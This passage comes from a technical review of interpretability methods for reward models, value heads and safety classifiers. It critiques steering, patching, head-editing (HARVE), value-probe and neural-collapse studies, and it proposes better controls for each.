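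The subtraction may have been too large. The residual stream carries a change at one layer into all the later ones, where the edit subtracts the difference again. The Skywork-Reward results fit this explanation, because the edited model strongly preferred plain text. Setting a feature to zero can't overshoot like this. A fairer comparison would subtract the difference at one layer, or null its direction, as Fein and colleagues did with length.

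Accuracy on the Normal split can also reveal damage that an average would partly hide. When Sun and colleagues selected features on Skywork-Reward and applied them to the Tulu 3 reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. To run the same test for length, a team could build the three splits from concise and padded versions of correct and incorrect answers.

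Another substitute is adding outputs. Probes for correctness, safety and other qualities can show whether an edit for length has also changed those qualities, and a model with 19 labelled heads already has such outputs. A team could also apply the original language model's token weights to the reward model's final hidden states and measure the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after steering. This measurement covers up to d directions. It works best if the reward model kept its language-model head during training, because otherwise the token weights may no longer match the hidden states.

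It is also possible to check whether an edited hidden state looks like an ordinary one. The *reward-lens* library fits a mean m and covariance matrix Σ to activations from ordinary answers, and flags an intervention if

√((h − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)) > 2.

This default threshold is much too low. The squared distance always averages to the number of dimensions, so an ordinary state in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 64 from the mean. A team should set the threshold using held-out answers, and will need more than 4,096 answers to estimate an invertible covariance matrix. Even then, a state can look ordinary but have serious side effects. For example, the longer, less correct answer in the example above could have an ordinary hidden state.

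### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf found no positive correlation, on average, between attribution (a component's contribution to the score difference along w) and the effect of patching that component. Each model's average comes from only three answer pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Nadaf used the roughly 695 pairs per model for the library's other analyses.

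The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to −0.067 in Skywork-Reward and from −0.282 to 0.125 in ArmoRM. In the helpfulness pair for Skywork-Reward, the last three feed-forward sublayers had the highest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward points), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest effects came from patching the first two feed-forward sublayers (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention sublayer (6.09 points). Nadaf argues that parallel parts of the network can compensate for a patched late sublayer, but that nothing can compensate for a damaged early one.

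This can't be right for the last feed-forward sublayer, because only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it. Replacing its output at the final token with its output at the other answer's final token must change the score by roughly its attribution, 5.60 points.

The way the library handles answers of different lengths probably explains the missing effect. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter one. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activation. Patching the last feed-forward sublayer then can't change the score, and other late sublayers can change it only through the few attention sublayers above them. This copying may also exaggerate the effects of early sublayers. After the prompt, the two answers have different words at the same positions, so an early patch mixes activations from two unrelated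 texts. The largest effect, 30 points, is almost five times the average score difference for helpfulness pairs (6.4).

Attribution and causal effect are still different quantities, and a team shouldn't infer one from the other. But this experiment doesn't show how much they differ in reward models. A better experiment would use many pairs of answers with the same number of tokens, differing in only a few words. That isn't possible for length, because a padded answer is always longer than a concise one. A team studying length could instead align the answers from the end, or patch only the final token.

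### Dose-response lines

Nadaf also steered the two reward models along six concept directions. For each direction v, rescaled to length 1, the library adds αv to the hidden state of the final token, for α between −2 and 2, and records the change in reward. In Skywork-Reward, plotting this change against α gave almost perfectly straight lines. Nadaf interprets this as strong evidence that the model represents each concept locally as a linear direction.

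If the library adds v to the last hidden state, the line has to be straight:

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v).

This holds for any vector v, including a random one. The slope is w·v, which equals the length of w times the cosine between v and w. Dividing each concept's slope by its cosine should therefore give the same number, the length of w.

| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope divided by cosine |
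| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column is nearly constant, which suggests that Nadaf steered the final layer, the library's default. The small differences probably come from the final normalisation, applied between the last hidden state and the head. Normalisation also curves the lines very slightly. If αv is a fiftieth as long as h, for example, the normalising factor changes by at most about 2%. The ratio varies more in ArmoRM, from 0.05 to 0.10, which is unsurprising because ArmoRM has no single reward direction.

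So the slopes in Skywork-Reward contain almost no information beyond the cosines, and neither shows that the vectors represent the concepts in their names. Two results give some reason to doubt that they do. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either vector raises the reward by a similar amount. Adding the verbosity vector also raises the reward, but when Nadaf tested Skywork-Reward on short and long versions of the same content, with only three pairs, it scored the long ones lower. The six vectors may share a component for something else, such as general answer quality.

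An informative test would steer an earlier layer, where the rest of the network could respond in a nonlinear way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a useful standard for success. A vector that changes the answer may not have recreated an activation that the model would compute by itself, so the steered activation should be compared with the natural one. For length, a team could do this in four steps:

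1. Compute the average difference between padded and concise answers at a middle layer, without rescaling it.
2. Add it to the hidden states of new concise answers and let the later layers run.
3. Compare the resulting rewards and later hidden states, pair by pair, with those of the actual padded answers.
4. Repeat with random vectors of the same length, and with incorrect answers.

The comparison has to be pair by pair because, at the last layer, adding the average difference reproduces the average change in reward on the fitting pairs by definition, apart from the effect of normalisation. The incorrect answers test whether length has the same effect in both contexts. Steering at the last layer can't reveal a difference between them, because a linear head gives every answer the same slope, w·v.

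### Editing the head

A team can also null a direction by editing w, as described earlier. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this for several directions at once. It introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model. About two thirds of the pairs are about law, policy and compliance. In one, a tenant asks how to respond to an eviction notice, and the flawed answer supports its advice with an invented court case. In these professional pairs, the flawed answers are on average 1% longer than the good ones, so length is mostly controlled for.

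The method works as follows:

1. For each reward model, choose the three or four professional categories with the lowest accuracy on the training pairs.
2. In each category, keep only the pairs where the model scored the flawed answer higher.
3. Average the difference in final hidden state, flawed minus good, and rescale it to length 1. This gives one direction per category.
4. Compute the matrix P that projects onto the space spanned by these directions.
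5. Replace w with w − αPw, choosing the strength α on separate pairs.

The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the good answer higher, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | α | Targeted, before | Targeted, after | Other, before | Other, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
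| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted categories, although the results in the table average 24.0. Both figures are large for so little data, since each direction comes from only 3 to 20 pairs and is tested on new pairs. The edit also beat fine-tuning on the same training pairs mixed with general preference data, but the fine-tuning was brief, at most about 180 updates. In the other categories, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points.

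The evidence on side effects outside the benchmark is weaker. Accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose in seven of the eight models, including by 20.7 points in RM-Mistral, but any edit that weakens a preference for elaborate formatting should raise accuracy on that split. In SteerRM, Hard accuracy rose while Easy accuracy fell. The Easy and Normal splits would therefore be a better test. Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench when choosing α. Even within the Hard split, GRM-Llama's accuracy on maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

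The edit multiplies the part of w within the projected space by 1 − α. All eight values of α are greater than 1, so the edit reverses this part rather than just removing it, and the edited models penalise what they used to reward. The multiplier is −0.1 for the weakest edit and −1.5 for the strongest.

Using only the training pairs that fooled the model, rather than all of them, raised the average cosine between a direction and w from −0.05 to 0.24. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but the increase would appear even if those pairs had no flaw in common. A fooled pair is by definition one where w·(h_flawed − h_good) is positive, so the average difference over such pairs must have a positive product with w. The gains on new pairs are much better evidence that the directions generalise.

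### Do the removed features interact?

To find out what the directions contain, Liu and colleagues split each one into two parts. They took the good answers in the categories not targeted and subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. They call this the style direction, s. Despite how they built it, it is not simply length. Within the training pairs, the difference along s had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count. Each category direction v then has a component along s and a remainder e orthogonal to it:

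v = cs + e, with c = v·s.

Removing the style direction from w lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.81 points on average. Removing the remainders raised it by 5.32 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.67. Liu and colleagues infer that the flaws depend on features that interact.

A linear head computes the reward as a sum over the components of h, so it can't create interactions between them, and the contribution of style doesn't depend on the remainder. Earlier layers may combine features in complicated ways, but changing w doesn't test those layers. The large joint effect must have another explanation, and there are at least two.

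The projection itself contains cross terms. The edit subtracts a multiple of (w·v)v from w, and substituting v = cs + e gives

(w·v)v = c²(w·s)s + (w·e)e + c(w·s)e + c(w·e)s.

The last two terms, the cross terms, appear only when we remove the full direction. With s = (1, 0), e = (0, 0.8), c = 0.6 and w = (1, 1), the first two terms add up to (0.36, 0.64) and the cross terms to (0.48, 0.48), so the cross terms are almost half of the edit. Removing s alone takes away w's entire style component, including any part that helped the model recognise good answers. This may be why removing style lowered accuracy by 15.4 points in the smaller InternLM2 model but raised it by 8.6 in GRM-Llama.

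Accuracy also has a threshold, because an edit changes it only by changing which answer in a pair scores higher. In one pair from the same example, the flawed answer differs from the good one by v, which adds w·v = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 points to the flawed answer's score. Other differences, in directions the edits don't change, add 0.5 points to the good answer's score, so the flawed answer leads by 0.9.

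| Removed from w | Lead of the flawed answer | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.9 | Wrong |
| Style | 0.3 | Wrong |
| Remainder | 0.1 | Wrong |
| Full direction | −0.5 | Right |

Editing either part alone does not correct the choice, but editing the full direction does. The two parts still don't interact, because their effects on the score add exactly (0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4). On a benchmark made up of such pairs, each partial edit would gain nothing and the joint edit would gain 100 points.

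We could tell how much each explanation contributes by reporting changes in the reward gap as well as accuracy, and by adding an edit that removes both s and e. At the same strength α, this edit must change every pair's reward gap by the sum of the changes from removing s and e separately, so any accuracy gain beyond the sum of the separate gains comes from the threshold. The difference between this edit and removing v alone shows the effect of the cross terms. Testing for real interactions would require intervening in an earlier layer and checking whether changing style and the remainder together moves the score by more than the sum of the separate changes.

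Liu and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with any of the edited models, a test that is important because of the negative weights. One of the targeted flaws is leaving out caveats such as "generally" or "in most cases". A head with zero weight on this direction wouldn't reward a chatbot for changing its caveats, but a negative weight rewards adding them, perhaps far beyond the number in any of the benchmark's good answers.

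## Checking a value head

A reward model scores a finished answer, while a value head estimates, after every token, how much more reward the current chatbot will get on average. If a correct maths answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, and the chatbot would finish a half-written solution correctly 60% of the time, the value at that point is 0.6. A better chatbot would finish the same text correctly more often, so the value would be higher.

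### A target that moves

Engineers usually train a value head during reinforcement learning by minimizing the squared error between its output and a target. The target for V(sₜ) can be the total reward that the answer went on to receive. In temporal-difference learning, the target is the next reward plus the head's discounted estimate for the next state, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). If there is no immediate reward, γ = 1, and the head outputs 0.6 at one state and 0.8 at the next, training moves the 0.6 toward 0.8.

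Both targets change as the chatbot improves. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems with automatic checkers. Its average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps, so the correct value for the same typical prompt rose by about 0.2. A value direction fitted early in training therefore needs to be tested again later.

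With a linear head, V = w·h + b, the output determines one direction of h, as a single reward does. But training with squared error also fits the absolute level of V, so the values have no unknown shift c(x) for each prompt, and we can compare them across prompts.

A length bias in a value head may also do little harm. Reinforcement learning updates the chatbot in proportion to (reward − value) ∇log π(y | x). If the value b doesn't depend on the answer y, its average contribution is

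Σ π(y | x) b ∇log π(y | x) = b ∇Σ π(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. An error in b makes the updates noisier without changing their average. The same holds token by token if b depends only on the text so far and the reward is the total actually earned. This protection disappears if the value replaces part of that reward, or if a search uses values to choose between partial answers.

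It also disappears if b depends on the answer it is subtracted from. When Choi and colleagues computed b from the hidden states of the same answer, the trained model averaged 40.7% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 50.1% when they used a second answer to the same prompt. A team should therefore check how a value head's values are used before nulling anything in it.

### A body shared with a policy head

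In some networks, such as the open chess engine Leela Chess Zero, the value head and the policy head read the same hidden states. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela's policy head learns to match how often a search visited each move, while its value head learns to predict the outcome of the game. In language models, the value head often sits on a separate network called a critic, which starts as a copy of the policy.

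Suppose a network computes both its value w·h and its next-token logits linearly from the hidden state h. Under the diversity condition, the next-token distribution determines all d dimensions of h up to an invertible linear map, so h = A h′, where h′ is the hidden state of any other network with the same distribution. The value then equals (Aᵀw)·h′, so it is also linear in h′, even if the other network has no value head. This guarantee does not cover a separate critic without a next-token softmax, and long training with strong weight decay could collapse the critic's last layer onto the single direction w.

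Chess networks often have more complicated heads. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that a recent version of Leela scores a move by taking the dot product of a vector for the starting square and a vector for the destination. We can multiply all the starting vectors by an invertible matrix and all the destination vectors by its inverse transpose without changing any score, and the matrix can differ between board positions. The move probabilities therefore don't determine a single linear map for all positions. The value head averages over the 64 squares, so a probe for what this head uses should read that average.

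Training may also use heads that are removed before deployment. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for example, adds heads that predict the next move's search results and the remaining length of the game. These heads constrain the shared body too, so counting only the deployed heads would miss some of its constraints.

### Many bins, about one direction

Some value heads divide the range of possible values into bins and predict a probability for each with a softmax. The value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. A head with 100 bins could determine up to 99 directions, but the training targets may use only one.

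Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, recommend a method called HL-Gauss. It replaces a target value y with a normal distribution of mean y and fixed standard deviation σ, and gives each bin the probability that falls inside it. For narrow bins with centres zᵢ, pᵢ is proportional to exp(−(zᵢ − y)²/2σ²). The y² terms cancel in the log-odds of two bins, which leaves

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) y/σ² − (zᵢ² − zⱼ²)/2σ².

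The second term is the same for every input, so fixed biases in the head can supply it. The first is the distance between the bins multiplied by a single number, y/σ², so a network that fits these targets needs only one direction g, with g·h = y/σ² and bin weights zᵢg. The resulting distributions over bins form an exponential family whose statistic is the bin centre.

Farebrother and colleagues set σ to 0.75 bin widths by default, so the bins are not narrow in practice. The log-odds between neighbouring bins are still nearly linear in y. For bins centred at 0 and 1, the exact log-odds of the upper bin relative to the lower one are −0.77 at y = 0, −2.33 at y = −1 and −3.96 at y = −2, which are drops of 1.56 and 1.62.

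Noisy targets can add directions. If the same state gets different targets at different times, the best prediction is the average of their histograms. Normally distributed noise of constant size only widens the histogram, and the log-odds remain nearly linear. But if training uses final rewards as targets, and half of a state's continuations earn 0 and half earn 1, the average histogram has two peaks. A state that always earns 0.5 has the same value but a histogram with one peak, so its log-odds are different.

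Another method, two-hot, splits the probability between the two bins nearest to y. The log-odds of the upper bin against the lower are log((y − zᵢ)/(zᵢ₊₁ − y)), which change quickly near a bin centre and slowly halfway between centres. So even if the hidden states lie on a line, equal changes in value correspond to unequal steps along it, and a linear probe will have systematic errors.

Other heads learn the whole distribution of returns (total future rewards). C51, an early example, has to distinguish a state that always returns 5 from one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, although both have a value of 5. It can therefore determine directions for risk as well as for the mean. How many it needs depends on the task:

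- If the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end and γ = 1, the probability of success describes the whole distribution, so one direction is enough.
- Chess has three outcomes, so a win/draw/loss head can determine two directions. It can distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing.

HL-Gauss often works better than squared error. Farebrother and colleagues report 40% better performance on Wordle, and *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) reports lower errors on most of 55 Atari games. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to better handling of noisy and moving targets, so the better results aren't evidence that the head carries more concepts. A team can test whether it does by computing the centred bin scores over many inputs and finding their singular values. If one singular value dominates and its bin weights rise linearly with zᵢ,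 the head is close to a scalar head.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the classic study of concepts in a network with a value head. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network has 20 blocks of layers, followed by a policy head and a value head. McGrath and colleagues fitted sparse linear probes to the 16,384 activations after each block, typically using 100,000 positions from human games. The concepts included 116 that they wrote themselves and the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function. Stockfish 8 is a conventional chess engine. As controls, they fitted probes that took the raw board as input and probes that predicted random targets.

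By the tenth block, a linear probe explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. This score is close to what a value head predicts, so a value-like quantity was linearly readable halfway through the network. But the policy head shares those blocks, and the experiment can't separate the influence of the two heads.

Probe accuracy for threats and material imbalance peaked early and then dropped sharply in later blocks of well-trained networks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards this information after using it or encodes it non-linearly. A team that probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network never represented threats.

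The probe's most extreme errors included 12 positions where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately. So the probe had learned something closer to AlphaZero's own assessment than to the Stockfish evaluation it was trained to predict.

McGrath and colleagues also used a regression to predict the value head's output from human concepts. Material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. The regression describes how the output depends on the concepts, and it would give the same results whether or not the hidden states had a direction for each concept.

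Later work leaves the question about value heads mostly open. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and tested them with four leading grandmasters, but it searched only for sparse linear vectors, so it can't show whether another form would fit better. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) study Leela's policy, not its value head.

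### Linear probes for expected success

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for value in the policy's own hidden states. Choi and colleagues replaced the critic with a linear probe that predicts the chatbot's average reward on a prompt. Its inputs are the hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the end of one answer's reasoning, plus the entropy (uncertainty) of the token probabilities. They computed the target from other answers to the same prompt, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the reward of the answer used in its input.

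On maths problems, the linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.834 with the average reward of eight answers. Seven nonlinear networks with the same inputs reached 0.754 to 0.814, although the best of them had a slightly smaller average error (0.117 compared with 0.124). These results are good evidence that a linear probe is enough here. Results at different layers are less informative because entropy alone gave a correlation of 0.780. The probe reached at least 0.807 at every layer tested, including the first, so the hidden states may have added little at some layers.

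Reasoning states alone gave 0.821 and prompt states alone gave 0.569, so most of the information appears after the model starts working on the problem. The probe had a higher correlation than a separately trained critic in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But those critics received only the prompt, so much of the probe's advantage could come from having access to an answer.

The probe remained accurate throughout reinforcement learning, but Choi and colleagues kept refitting it to recent answers. A team could check whether the value direction itself stays the same by freezing a probe at one checkpoint and testing it at later ones. If only the scale or offset has changed, the old probe will still rank prompts correctly.

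*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a linear probe on the last prompt token's activation to predict whether a model's program will pass its tests. After the researchers removed the part of each activation that prompt length predicts linearly, the probe had an average AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The activations could still contain other simple cues to difficulty, such as the type of task. The probe may also transfer poorly to different tasks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier work in which correctness probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones.

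### The sparse reward subsystem

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked how many coordinates of h are needed to predict value. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units, then kept only the inputs with the largest total weights. With less than 1% of the coordinates, the probe predicted success before the answer began about as well as it did with all the coordinates. They call the retained coordinates value neurons.

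This result shows that a nonlinear probe needs only a few coordinates, but it doesn't show that the value is represented linearly. If the value were the product of two coordinates, as formality was in model B, the probe could succeed with those two inputs while every linear probe failed. A linear value direction could also be spread over all the coordinates.

Xu and colleagues included a linear probe on the full hidden state. Across four models and two benchmarks, its average AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons and 0.62 for question length. We can't conclude that value is encoded nonlinearly, because the two probes were trained differently and the value-neuron results used the best pruning level. The right control is a linear probe on the same coordinates with the same training. A nonlinear probe on a random 1% of coordinates would also show whether the choice of coordinates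 matters.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer lowered accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates left accuracy at 73.4% or higher. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 barely affected scores on two factual-recall benchmarks. But zeroing a coordinate removes everything it encodes, and errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

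Many of the coordinates seem to exist before reinforcement learning. The top 1% of coordinates in the base model and the top 1% in each of two versions trained from it had an overlap of 0.28 to 0.29 (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set), compared with 0.005 by chance. A critic that starts as a copy of a language model may therefore inherit value information, though coordinates with persistently large activations could produce the same overlap.

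They also found coordinates that predict temporal-difference errors, the changes in expected reward from one step to the next, again with a nonlinear probe. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues found similar signals in Llama 3 70B using sparse autoencoders, whose features are directions (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

### Reading value and changing choices

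A linear value signal may not control what the model does. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models as agents in small mazes and on a simulated shopping site. In the mazes, a linear probe predicted how close each move would bring the agent to the goal. On the shopping site, a probe compared two products by the average reward of 40 continuations from each.

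In the mazes, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34–58% of states, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. On the shopping site, the figures were 40–44% and 8–13%. The maze result doesn't show that the models compute the value of a move, because their hidden states also encode the known map very accurately, and the probe may have learned to combine parts of that map. The maze probe was also trained to predict the shortest distance to the goal, whereas a value head would predict the agent's own expected reward.

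Steering along the probe vectors had weak and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues then regressed differences in hidden states on differences in value to estimate how h changes with value. Adding the resulting vectors shifted choices more reliably, especially in later layers. This fits the earlier distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors.

When the probe was used to pick an action and the second kind of vector to promote it, maze success rose from 14% to 30% in the weakest model and from 59% to 68% in the strongest. But the maze vectors came from pairs of prompts that marked a cell as blocked or free, so they may also carry information about walls. A team could check this by adding the vectors in mazes where the same wall doesn't affect the best route.

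## Checking a classifier

Engineers build text classifiers for safety filtering in several ways, and the outputs of each kind determine different parts of the hidden states.

| Classifier | What two models with the same outputs must share, up to a linear map | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network with C classes | At most C − 1 directions | Last |
| Network with K independent yes-or-no labels | At most K directions | Last |
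| Language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" as a token | Up to d directions if all token probabilities match, one if only the verdict does | Last |
| Linear probe on a chatbot's hidden states | One direction | The one the probe reads |

After fine-tuning on verdicts, the token-based filter gives nearly all the probability to two tokens, and differences among the others barely show in its outputs. We should therefore treat it as a two-class network at the verdict position, even though its softmax covers the whole vocabulary.

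A probe doesn't change the network it reads, so it can't erase anything from it. But engineers often attach probes to a chatbot's middle layers, where the theorem about its softmax doesn't apply.

### Collapse onto a simplex

Training a classifier long after it has stopped making errors can give its last layer a very regular shape. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and found four changes:

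1. The hidden states in each class shrink toward their average.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. They form a regular simplex in C − 1 dimensions, which is a pair of opposite points for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The cosine between any two averages is −1/(C − 1).
3. The head's weight vectors line up with the class averages.
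4. The network picks the class whose average is nearest to h.

In a collapsed classifier, the probe vector and the difference of means for a label point in the same direction. This result doesn't extend to concepts outside the labels.

The average cosine between class averages is a common check for the simplex, but it can't distinguish a simplex from other arrangements of equally long vectors centred at zero. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that the average cosine of C such vectors is always −1/(C − 1). For example, it is −1/3 for four class averages whether they form a square or a regular tetrahedron. A team should look at the spread of the cosines instead. With two classes, the centred averages are always opposite, so only the shrinking of each class around its average is informative.

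Collapse can also reach earlier layers, so moving a probe back by one layer may not help. Rangamani and Unal cite studies that found collapse in the middle layers of classifiers, and they found the same in regression networks.

### A topic that the labels ignore

Suppose a filter is trained on prompts about chemistry and finance, with labels only for harm. Its hidden representation of a prompt is h = (H, εT), where H is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for safe ones, and T is +1 for chemistry and −1 for finance. The head uses only the first coordinate, so its output doesn't depend on ε. A penalty on the size of h favours a small ε, and at complete collapse ε is zero and h no longer encodes the topic.

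Suppose training stops at ε = 0.01. The probe vector (0, 100) still recovers T exactly, even though topic accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance and the layer looks collapsed. In a real network, the probe's accuracy would depend on the other variation in that coordinate. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.001, the two topics are 20 standard deviations apart. If its standard deviation is 0.01, the topics are only 2 standard deviations apart, and the best probe gets about 16% of prompts wrong.

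A team could easily miss this signal, because this probe needs a weight of 100 and most fitting methods penalise large weights. The team can avoid the problem by subtracting each class's average from h and rescaling the remainder.

Correlated labels can also make the topic look easier to read than it is. Suppose there are equal numbers of chemistry and finance prompts, and 80% of the chemistry prompts are harmful but only 20% of the finance prompts are. Even at ε = 0, a "topic" probe that reads H is right 80% of the time. Its AUC among harmful prompts alone is 0.5, which shows that it isn't reading the topic. At ε = 0.01, the difference of means between the topics is (1.2, 0.02). This difference is almost parallel to the harm direction, so nulling the difference would remove over 99.9% of the harm signal. Taking the difference separately among harmful and safe prompts, then averaging the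 two, gives (0, 0.02), which is the topic direction.

Trained image networks do keep such small signals. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until its hidden states collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones. They used a clustering method to guess the original classes from the hidden states, then trained a linear classifier on those guesses. It identified the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes over the data. The two classes in most pairs look very different, though, so a subtler distinction might not survive.

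### Do text classifiers collapse?

According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the conditions for neural collapse include noise-free labels and training that continues after the error reaches zero. Moderation labels are probably noisy, because people disagree about what is harmful. Still, *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse can be partial and begins before the network reaches perfect accuracy.

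Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in four fine-tuned classifiers and found no sign of it within the usual length of training. One classifier was a BERT model (a small language model) that labels online comments as toxic or not. In the comment data, toxicity is correlated with whether a comment mentions a group such as a religion or race, so these mentions are like the topic in the example.

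Their main experiments suggest a fix that doesn't need a concept direction. They kept the hidden states, discarded the head and trained a new one on separate data. This improved accuracy on the group with the highest error rate when the new data had a better balance of groups, but not when the balance was unchanged. A team whose filter flags harmless comments for mentioning a religion could therefore try retraining the head on balanced data before editing any hidden states.

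Ordinary language models are even further from collapse. In 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Abrahao grouped late-layer hidden states by the token that came next. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in 13 models and 69% in the other. Abrahao explains part of this spread with a lower bound, proved only for a binary case, which shows that the hidden states for a category can't shrink to a point if the context affects which token in that category comes next.

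This bound does not guarantee that a verdict-only filter's hidden states vary among unsafe inputs, because the answer to all of them is the single token "unsafe". If the filter had to answer with a different token for each kind of harm, its hidden states would have to vary with the kind of harm. A newly fine-tuned filter may still keep much of the variation of the language model it was tuned from, but this has to be measured.

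### Enough labels force a linear representation

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that a network that solves enough varied tasks optimally must represent the variables behind them in a nearly linear form. This result applies to classifiers with many yes-or-no labels.

In their setting, a vector x* of D variables underlies each example. The network receives n observations of the form f(x* + noise). The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation s in each variable, and f is a fixed map that may be highly nonlinear but never gives two different inputs the same output. Task i asks whether cᵢ·x* > bᵢ, where cᵢ has length 1, so its boundary is flat in the space of variables. "Optimal" means that the network outputs the correct probability for each task, given its observations. The proof has four steps:

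1. The best estimate of x* is the average μ of the n noisy vectors, with a standard error of s/√n. The map f loses no information, so it doesn't change this estimate.
2. The correct probability for task i is Φ(kᵢ√n/s), where kᵢ = cᵢ·μ − bᵢ is the signed distance from μ to the boundary and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.
3. Φ is strictly increasing, so the probability determines kᵢ.
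4. Each task now supplies an equation, cᵢ·μ = kᵢ + bᵢ. If there are at least D tasks and their vectors span all D dimensions, only one μ satisfies them all.

So far this shows only that the outputs determine μ. The linearity comes from the sigmoid. If zᵢ is the network's score for task i before the sigmoid, then σ(zᵢ) is close to Φ(0.59zᵢ), so kᵢ is roughly 0.59zᵢs/√n. The scores are linear in h, so μ is approximately linear in h too.

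The noise is essential because it requires the network's output to depend on the distance to the boundary. Without it, every correct probability is 0 or 1, so a point just past the boundary gets the same output as one far beyond it.

The approximation gets worse as the network becomes more confident. At 1, 2, 3 and 4 standard errors from a boundary, the exact scores are 1.67, 3.76, 6.61 and 10.36, so equal steps in the variable produce larger and larger increases in the score.

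Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 24 tasks with two variables, then fitted a linear probe on three quadrants of the variable space and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, and noise limits even a perfect estimate to about 0.98. The representation was thus closer to linear than the exact scores would suggest, probably because errors far from a boundary barely increase the loss when the probability is already near 1. With fewer tasks than variables, the probes generalised badly. Once there were as many tasks as variables, probes on small GPT-2-style transformers generalised almost perfectly, while recurrent networks sometimes needed more tasks. Correlation between the two variables had little effect on generalisation until it exceeded 0.97.

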